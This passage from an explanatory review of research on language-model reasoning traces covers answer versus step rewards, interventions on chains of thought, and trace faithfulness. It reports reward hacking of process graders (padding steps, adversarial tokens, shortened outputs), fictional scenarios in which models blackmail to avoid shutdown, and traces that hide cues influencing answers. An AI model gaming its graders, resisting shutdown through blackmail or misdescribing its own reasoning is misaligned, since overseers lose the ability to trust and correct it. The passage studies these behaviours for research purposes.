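A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is

μ = ca + (1 − c)b

In the version of GRPO that Wen and colleagues analyse, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A valid trace earns a on average, so its expected advantage is

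(a − μ)/σ = (1 − c)(a − b)/σ

For an invalid trace, it is

(b − μ)/σ = −c(a − b)/σ

If a is greater than b, the first is positive and the second is negative. The reward then favours valid traces, even though it is based only on the final answer. The proof also assumes that the group of attempts is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

On the long word problems that Puduppully and colleagues tested, their model wrote valid traces 42% of the time, and answered correctly after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones. If GRPO started from that model, the expected advantage would be about +0.7 for a valid trace and −0.5 for an invalid one. As c approaches 1, the push towards valid traces weakens, because nearly every trace is already valid.

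To test the idea, Wen and colleagues needed a measure that gives no credit for a right answer with bad steps. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. If R of G sampled attempts are right, then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − R choose K) / (G choose K)

Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, replaces R with V, the number of attempts with both a right answer and a valid trace. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts. Four have the right answer, and one of those four also has a valid trace. Pass@2 is 67%, but CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

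One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on answers. With enough attempts, the original model caught up on Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts gives the correct answer. Other researchers had taken this result as a sign that such training adds no new ability. But on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every K up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

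They also repeated the training themselves. Among right answers, the share with valid traces rose from the start, but slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, answer accuracy rose faster than this share of valid traces among right answers. Rewarding answers seems to improve the steps, but it stops doing so once every attempt in a group is right, because all the attempts earn the same reward.

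All the trace measurements depend on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an LLM judge with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had it check each trace several times, reported results for lenient, majority and strict rules, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. Repeated checks reduce random errors but not systematic ones. Judges in the physics audit often missed a flawed step when the final answer was right, and if the judge here missed flaws more often in the trained model's traces, the results would exaggerate that model's lead.

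### When the condition fails

An answer reward does not favour valid traces if a equals b, and it favours invalid ones if b is larger. Wen and colleagues accept that this can happen when a model has learned a false association that happens to give the right answer. Multiple-choice questions also raise b. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) attributes right answers after flawed reasoning to random guessing and to wrong options that are too easy to rule out, so it recommends adding more options and making the wrong ones harder to rule out. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model looked at a picture of two magnets with their south poles facing each other, concluded that they attract, and still chose the right option, which would have earned full marks under an answer reward.

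The model must also produce some valid traces to begin with. If c is 0, GRPO has none to reinforce, no matter how large a would be.

A less obvious problem is that b is an average over very different traces. Suppose the traces for a problem fall into three groups:

| Kind of trace | Share of traces | Right answers | Reward relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 40% | 90% | +0.42 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 95% | +0.47 |
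| Muddled | 50% | 5% | −0.43 |

Here a is 90% and b only 20%, so the condition holds easily. GRPO will make valid traces more common at first, but it favours the shortcut more. Once the muddled traces have disappeared, b is 95%, which is higher than a, so further training makes valid traces less common. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall during training, which would prevent this, but their theorem does not guarantee that it will fall.

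Even a large gap between a and b may not be enough to raise trace validity. GRPO lowered it in one of the maze models, where a valid trace almost guaranteed a correct route. One possible reason is that training changes token probabilities and affects validity only indirectly. If a careful search often runs out of space and a looser one usually finishes, the reward will favour the looser one.

Ren and colleagues suspect that answer rewards also explain the shortcuts they found in contest and science problems. Guessing an answer and checking it earns more reward than giving up, and the reward does not distinguish guessing from deriving the answer. They suggest a controlled training experiment to test this conjecture.

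### Rewards for steps return

One such experiment, in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, compares rewarding the final answer with rewarding the whole solution. The "miracle steps" in the title are sudden jumps to the right result without a valid derivation. In one example, a model has to find a pair of functions that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it tries f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is correct, but it checks only n = 1 before declaring the problem solved.

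The researchers suspected that models often have such answers available before they start reasoning. They made a model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Across four sets of problems, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had used a miracle step and 63% for problems where it had reached the right answer through other kinds of faulty solutions. The researchers consider memorisation a likely contributor but do not claim to have proved it. In Wen and colleagues' terms, a memorised answer raises b, because the model can give it after any trace.

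To discourage this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. A rubric might require the model to check that it is not dividing by zero, or to show that a pattern holds beyond a few cases. A smaller model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 9,000 problems, rewarding one for correct final answers and the other for its rubric score.

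| AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts per problem | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one right answer with sound steps | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The rubric reward improved both measures, but it improved the steps more. These figures measure success in at least one of 1,024 attempts, which is much easier than success in a single attempt, so they are not ordinary accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but the rubric-trained model also led on the three other benchmarks and with fewer attempts.

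Across the benchmarks, the number of miracle steps in solutions with correct answers fell from 175 to 50, and cases where the model ignored a condition for using an operation fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for small mistakes. Rewarding sound reasoning thus reduced the errors that take the place of an argument, but added some harmless ones that an audit of every false statement would still count.

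Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the solutions that trained the grader, and judged the final results. The researchers compared its judgments with human ones and found no bias toward the rubric-trained model. But they could not separate the benefit of having a rubric from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

#### Step scores as a filter

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answer reward and uses step scores only to choose which attempts the model learns from. In one setting, the model writes 16 attempts at a problem and the method keeps 8, balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers as far as possible. It selects the right answers with the highest average step scores, and selects wrong answers either by lowest score or at random. GRPO then trains the model on the selected attempts.

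For comparison, they trained other models on a blend, in which they added the average step score directly to the answer reward. The table gives answer accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with the better version of the filter for each model:

| Starting model | Answer reward | Blend | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
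| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

One version of the filter raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, but the other did slightly worse than the plain answer reward on Llama. The blend lowered accuracy for all three models.

The filter also had a modest effect on the steps. Ye and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the 7B model's correct answers to test problems for flawed reasoning. It found flaws in 8% of these answers after training with the answer reward alone and in 6% after training with the filter. In an earlier sample, taken before any reinforcement learning, a Claude model had found flaws in 26% of correct answers. The samples may differ in difficulty, but if they are roughly comparable, the answer reward removed most of the flawed reasoning and the filter removed a little more. This fits Wen and colleagues' prediction better than the idea that answer rewards generally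 encourage bad reasoning.

The researchers also had a model continue from the intermediate steps of solutions with right answers. Continuations from the filtered model's steps succeeded 9% to 37% more often, depending on the benchmark. This is evidence that the steps became more useful, but it doesn't show that more of them were correct.

#### Better answers with worse traces

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a case where the two effects went in opposite directions. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They tested accuracy on 1,319 problems and had the traces for 45 of them assessed for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

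| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy, 10 points above the answer reward, but the lowest share of valid traces. The paper's abstract says this reward produced more valid steps, but the paper's results contradict that. The model often wrote too many steps, repeated itself or digressed before returning to the right calculation. The difference between 40% and 22% of traces is only eight problems, so it is uncertain.

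The reward checked whether each number appeared in the reference solution, not whether the steps formed a consistent argument. It probably helped a weak model because a partly correct attempt still earned some reward, whereas an answer reward gives nothing until the whole calculation is correct. This benefit comes from frequent feedback and doesn't require the finished trace to be valid.

### Gaming the step grader

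The blend's failure shows how using a learned grader for part of the reward can go wrong. Ye and colleagues found that responses kept getting longer as the model added wordy, repetitive steps that raised its average step score. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.55. Adding eight trivial steps that score 1 each raises the average to 0.91, although the bad step is still there. The product of the scores would stay at 0.18 and the minimum at 0.2.

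A different formula does not help if the grader misjudges the bad step. OpenAI's large grader accepted a wrong solution to a problem about two bags, Alice's and Bob's, that each start with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up the same. The solution gave 1/6 instead of 1/3 because it counted only five favourable cases, although Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from. Such a mistake results in one wrong answer when the grader only selects solutions, but in training the model can learn to repeat whatever earned the undeserved score.

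In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME problems using only the scores of process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in score to style. The high scores were clearly wrong, but the low accuracy is weak evidence of what a stronger model would achieve, because a model this small would have solved few AIME problems anyway.

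Their tests without training point to the same weakness. When they paired a solution with an unrelated problem, one grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, usually still gave the solution a high score, while another, Skywork-7B, usually lowered its score. In a separate test, they added 100 specially chosen tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore", to flawed solutions. This raised the average score from Skywork-1.5B, the smaller version of Skywork-7B, from 0.24 to 0.95. Skywork-7B's average rose only from 0.29 to at most 0.35.

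With the added tokens, the Qwen grader's average score fell instead of rising. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because they used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so raising one step's score did not help if another stayed low. Training against this grader failed in a different way. The model learned to write so little that there were hardly any steps to mark wrong.

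## Experiments that change or resample steps while the model reasons

Rewards change a model through training. To find out whether a wrong step harms the answer, researchers can instead take a finished model and interfere with its text while it works on a problem. They can stop it at any point, edit what it has written and let it carry on. If a model has just written "6 × 4 = 24" in the rolls problem, there are three ways to test that line:

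- **Alter it.** The experimenter changes 24 to 26, or inserts a false line, and the model continues. If it answers 17, the wrong step did harm. If it answers 15, it corrected the error or did not use the line.
- **Remove it.** If the model still answers 15, it did not need the line, or it worked out the product again later.
- **Resample from it.** The model continues many times from just before the line and many times from just after it. The difference between the two shares of right answers measures how much the line mattered.

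The experimenter also decides whether the model may keep reasoning or has to answer at once. If it has to answer at once, it cannot repair an error, so the same edit can look much more harmful.

### Edits the model would not have written

Resampling uses only text the model produced itself. An inserted error may be unlike anything the model would write at that point, so the model may react to it differently than it does to its own mistakes.

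In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into a model's reasoning. They used fictional scenarios in which the model may resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. The effect was much larger when the model generated candidate sentences at the insertion point and the researchers picked one with the desired meaning. Some of these sentences stopped the blackmail entirely.

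The results were less clear for mathematics problems. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next lines in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for sentences the model generated itself. But the average effect, on a scale from 0 to 5, was slightly larger for the model's own sentences (3.8 compared with 3.5), so inserting text the model didn't write does not bias every experiment in the same direction.

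Reasoning models often notice an edit. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace runs:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

Kang and colleagues changed one number in the trace, such as the second 511 to 611. Averaged over the steps, the model followed the altered number (611 + 30 = 641) only 39.3% of the time. They take the other cases as a sign that the model did not always depend on the step. However, the correct 511 was still in the text a few tokens earlier, so the model may still have been using the trace when it wrote 541.

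They then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the results by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Reasoned with the error but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |
| Added a contrived step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

In one contrived step, the model turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325, which equals 427, so it had apparently already computed the result it needed to reach. The model can probably do these easy sums without any steps, so the high rate of recovery may not carry over to harder problems. Kang and colleagues also argue that an edit can change how the model computes, in which case its reaction does not show how it would have used the original step.

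### What a wrong step does to the answer

Errors at the start of a trace seem especially harmful to final-answer accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems from two small open reasoning models. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, made the model answer from that step alone, and called the step correct if the answer was right. For the model they report in most detail, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower after an incorrect first step.

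This is a correlation, and differences in difficulty could produce it even if a wrong first step did no harm. For example, a model might get the first step right 90% of the time and the final answer right 90% of the time on an easy problem, while both figures are 10% on a hard one. If the first step and the answer are independent within each problem, pooling equal numbers of traces from the two problems gives a final accuracy of 82% after a right first step and 18% after a wrong one.

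Liao and colleagues reduced this problem by removing questions that a model always or never solved and splitting the rest into three groups by final accuracy. The drop was 43% in the hardest group and 33% in the easiest. If these figures are percentage points, difficulty alone cannot explain the result for the hardest group, because final accuracy on its questions ranged only from 0% to 33%.

But the definition of a correct first step makes the gap hard to interpret. A step counts as correct if the model can already give the right answer from it, so the comparison is partly between traces that have reached the answer and traces that haven't yet. An unfinished first step would count as incorrect even if it contained no false statements.

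In another experiment, the researchers altered a correct solution that the model had written after its trace. They deleted the sentences that gave the final answer and used the rest, followed by "Alternatively", as the opening of a new trace. In one version, they also replaced any remaining instances of the right answer with a number that was off by 1 or 10.

| Model | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number |
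|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The wrong number clearly hurt accuracy, but a nearly complete solution with a false result misleads a model more than a single wrong line does. The version with the right number also nearly gave the answer away, so part of the drop came from losing that help. Liao and colleagues later built a benchmark that pairs questions with faulty first steps, and the accuracy of eight open reasoning models fell by at most 11.4% on it.

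#### Easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step at a time in solutions that had originally reached the right answer, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. They used GSM8K, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

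| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On GSM8K, the researchers changed numbers and operations, while on the other two tests they inserted claims such as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. To separate the type of edit from the difficulty of the task, they also changed numbers in BBH's long arithmetic problems, and Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose to 64.5%. When they inserted false claims into GSM8K solutions, the rate was only 6.5%. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered, as adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as more than doubling it.

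These results fit the theory that models depend on written steps mainly in long serial calculations. The model may instead be less reliable on hard problems and sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the edit. However, Jia and Mu found that wrong answers tended to follow continuations that reused words from the inserted text, which suggests that the edit often caused the error. Their automatic labels overstated the harm on BBH. In a random sample, human annotators found errors that carried through in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the labels. The human figure was still higher for BBH than for MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (none).

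The low rates for the DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model of the three, may mean that reasoning models check their work more. But Jia and Mu altered its visible solution rather than its raw trace. The model had already worked through the problem once by then, so it had less need to rely on the altered line.

#### Detours in a derivation

A model's training can determine how badly a disturbed step affects it. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations such as

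−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122

Some copies learned to write the new equation after every operation, others only after several operations, and one copy wrote only the operations themselves. While a model was solving a problem, the researchers sometimes replaced its next operation with a random one. In this example, a copy that wrote every equation recovered:

1. Subtract 10 from both sides: −4(2x + 13) = −132.
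2. Add 5 to both sides (the inserted operation): −4(2x + 13) + 5 = −127.
3. Subtract 5 from both sides: −4(2x + 13) = −132.
4. Divide both sides by −4: 2x + 13 = 33.
5. Subtract 13 and divide by 2: x = 10.

The inserted operation is useless but not false, since adding 5 to both sides leaves the solution unchanged. The trace stays valid as long as the model takes the detour into account. The two extremes compare as follows:

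| | Writes every equation | Writes only the operations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without interference | 97.3% | 58.7% |
| Right answers when 30% of operations are random | 190 | 428 |
| Right answers with a wrong derivation | At most 3% | 16.6% without interference, up to 35% with it |

The copy that wrote every equation was far more accurate, but interference hurt it much more. When it got one equation wrong, it usually derived the next one from the mistake. Copies that wrote equations less often were more likely to get back to a correct one. If the researchers inserted an equation from another problem, the copy that wrote every equation tended to switch to solving that problem.

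At the other extreme, the copy that wrote only operations appears robust only because it made little use of its steps. Another copy, trained to answer with no steps, scored almost the same, at 56.4%. Errors in a trace can therefore do little harm simply because the trace was contributing nothing. Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing out the intermediate state at moderate intervals, as a compromise between accuracy and robustness. Their evidence comes from one small, narrowly trained model, and a large reasoning model has many more ways to check an equation.

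#### Errors that encourage more errors

A mistake can also lead to new ones when no later calculation uses it. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. This could be one reason why errors cluster.

Telling the model to check its earlier work did not fully remove the effect. Hiding older turns was more effective. Gemma 3 12B kept going correctly for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it held, the better the model did. This remedy suits only tasks where each turn depends only on the latest state, so it would not help with a proof that relies on a result from 50 lines earlier.

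### Supplying right steps

Researchers can also insert correct steps. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 449 problems from university courses. One problem is to find how close a heavy block gets to a wall while a light puck bounces between them. The researchers divided each instructor's solution into sub-questions with answers, which people checked. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash parts of the solutions to the problems it had failed.

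When the model was given all the earlier units, its accuracy on the next sub-question was usually about 80% to 90%. It could do the individual steps but could not reliably combine them. Sub-questions with their answers improved its final answers more than sub-questions alone, and the gap was largest in the middle of the solutions. A single unit with its answer helped nearly as much as a long list of sub-questions without answers.

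A correct intermediate value therefore helps, and knowing which steps to take is not enough. But each supplied answer also solves part of the problem, so some improvement was to be expected. The experiment does not show that the model needs a valid trace of its own, since it might have reached the final answer another way.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at every tenth of their length, gave each partial trace back to the model that wrote it, and made the model choose an answer immediately. They tested five open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a larger and broader multiple-choice test. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. Much of the improvement came in the last 40%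 of the trace.

To see whether the content was responsible, they replaced the traces with other text of the same length:

| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

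The small maze models did well after training on swapped traces, but these larger models gained nothing from a trace that belonged to another question and sometimes lost a good deal of accuracy. Part of the difference is that the larger models were not trained to ignore irrelevant traces. For models like these, which are closer to o1 and o3, the trace has to be about the problem. The researchers did not check the steps, so the results don't show that every statement in the trace has to be true. More reasoning also sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered 7% to 11% of questions correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full one.

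Ballon and colleagues also gave a stronger model the start of a weaker model's trace, in cases where the weaker model would have answered wrongly at that point. These are the shares of right answers on GPQA Diamond:

| Part of the weaker model's trace | Stronger model answers at once | Stronger model keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 21% to 34% | 43% to 68% |
| First 80% | 16% to 25% | 26% to 50% |

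The models recovered from many bad starts by reasoning further, which a test that requires an immediate answer would have missed. The lower figures for longer traces suggest that a model finds it harder to escape a mistake after writing more text that supports it. But the questions that the weaker model was still getting wrong after 80% of its trace were probably also harder.

### Decorative steps

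If models used every step, deleting any of them should hurt. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it has almost no effect on the model's answer, however useful it looks. They measure the effect by slightly changing the numbers in a step and making the model answer at once. They do this twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed as well, and average the sizes of the two effects:

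score = ½ (|effect with intact steps| + |effect with altered steps|)

Each effect is a difference in the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose altering a step lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The answer depends little on this step when the earlier steps are intact, but the step can partly make up for errors in them. A test that altered only this step would measure just the drop of 0.02.

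On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME problems, steps written by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average score of around 0.03, and only 2.3% were important enough to score above 0.7. Some decorative steps were checks. In one example, the model verified a result correctly, but after the researchers altered the earlier numbers, it didn't use that check and gave a wrong answer.

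Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. The researchers also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on traces with low-scoring steps removed. Its average trace on MATH shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

Models can also finish a trace without access to most of it. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B to the problem and its most recent tokens while it reasoned. The model kept 75% of its usual accuracy with the last 70 tokens on GSM8K and the last 400 on MATH problems, although its correct traces averaged roughly 1,000 and 4,000 tokens or more. With the same number of tokens picked at random from the trace, it kept 0% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH. The recent text evidently contained what the model needed to continue, much like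 the latest partial result in a chain of permutations. The model no longer needed the older steps by then, but it may well have used them to produce the recent ones.

Deleting a sentence also does not necessarily remove its idea. Macar and colleagues found that models often restated the idea later, so they resampled until it no longer appeared. In the blackmail scenarios, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no influence on the decision. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome much more. After a single deletion, the two kinds of sentence would have seemed about equally important.

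### Measuring the importance of a step

The scores of Zhao and colleagues depend on immediate answers, which can undervalue a step that only pays off later. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, let the model finish its reasoning and measure a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is the change in the probability of the final answer when the step is added:

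advantage of step t = P(answer | steps 1 to t) − P(answer | steps 1 to t − 1)

The "answer" can be the correct one or the one that the model originally gave. The researchers estimated each probability from 50 continuations.

In one trace about a geometry problem, two sentences that look equally important had different effects on the probability of the model's final answer, which was correct. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, and the probability did not change. At step 305, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, which did contain a sign error. The probability then rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

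With only 50 continuations, chance can move an estimate near 50% by several points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts along the whole trace, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 points. About 2% of steps met this standard when the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 ran with thinking mode off, and fewer did when it was on. Traces for AIME problems almost always had at least one such step, while traces for easier problems often had none.

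#### A turning point in a base-16 problem

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with 100 continuations per sentence. In one example, a model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has.

1. The model notes that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20.
2. At sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal and check. It gets 419,430.
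3. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number has 19 binary digits.
4. The model notices the conflict, rechecks its arithmetic, and finds that the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110.

The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to try another method but had not yet produced a result. Making the model answer immediately did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

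The same pattern held across 20 traces for ten problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer most when the model could continue, while calculations mattered most when it had to answer immediately. The sample is small, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single decision is most likely to change the final answer. In Du and colleagues' larger sample, calculations were also among the most consequential steps in right answers with thinking mode on.

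#### Why most steps change so little

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Each step starts from the probability that the step before it left behind, so the advantages in a trace add up to the total change:

sum of all advantages = P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | no steps)

If a model starts with a 0.5 probability of answering correctly and ends with the right answer, the changes in that probability across its steps add up to 0.5. The average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues is 144 sentences, so an even split would be about 0.0035 per sentence. Individual steps can add more, but large gains are possible only if other steps cause large losses or many steps change almost nothing.

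A step also has a small advantage if the model was going to write it anyway. In the rolls problem, nearly every continuation will contain 6 × 4 = 24, so seeing that line barely improves the forecast, even though the line can be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a long logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Every part of the calculation may be needed, yet each has an advantage of zero because the model gets it right on any attempt.

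An error in a low-advantage step can therefore still lead to a wrong answer. If an experimenter changes 24 to 26, a model that relies on the line may answer 17, even though the original line had almost no advantage. Finding the sign error had a higher advantage because the model often missed it. A step has a high advantage when the model could otherwise reach either a right or a wrong answer and the step makes the right one much more likely.

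#### Likely success from the first step

Du and colleagues also compared whole traces, counting a response as likely to succeed when continuations led to the right answer more than half the time. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61% when thinking mode was turned on. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins, and less because it recovers during the response.

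The measurement does not support such a strong conclusion. A 90% chance of a correct answer at the first step means that the model will probably be right after it writes the rest of its trace. It may not have the answer yet, and may still need hundreds of calculations that it performs reliably. The 61% is also likely to be too high, because the researchers left out thinking responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, which probably came from harder problems.

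#### Judging importance from the text

Finding out which steps matter takes thousands of continuations, which would be unnecessary if readers could identify those steps from the text. Du and colleagues asked language models to rate the importance of each step from the text alone. Larger models did better than chance, but even the best scored only about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

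Training helped the models identify consequential steps, mainly in responses with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% of those in responses with wrong answers were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% of those in responses with right answers. Consequential steps may have been easier to identify in responses with wrong answers because they were often the steps that stated the answer.

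## Whether the written steps describe the computation behind the answer

A written step can change a model's answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. A reasoning trace is faithful only if it matches the computation that produced the answer, and valid steps are neither necessary nor sufficient for that match.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. If a user then asks how it got 95, it describes the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. These steps are valid but unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe the computation that produced the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which summarises Anthropic's research, reports that one pathway in the network approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9.

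Version C of the rolls problem could be the reverse case. It reads 6 × 4 = 26 and 26 − 9 = 17. If the network produced 26 and then subtracted 9, the trace accurately records a wrong calculation, so it is invalid but faithful.

Researchers often assume that the written steps describe the model's computation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

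### Cues planted in the question

When experimenters plant an influence on a model's answer, they know what a faithful trace should mention. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They added biases to the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct options. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result ruled out the simple picture in which the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

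In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with no cue.
2. It gets the same question with a cue that points to a wrong option, for example a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the researcher counts the model as influenced.
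4. A grader reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of cue-influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the cue. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rates were mostly much higher, but they depended on the grader. One grader was the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The other counted any trace with certain key phrases as acknowledging the cue and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

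| Model | Key phrases, then panel | Claude as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
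| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 39% in one study and 75% in the other. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and a possible update to the model. The rates therefore depend on the cues and the grader as well as the model.

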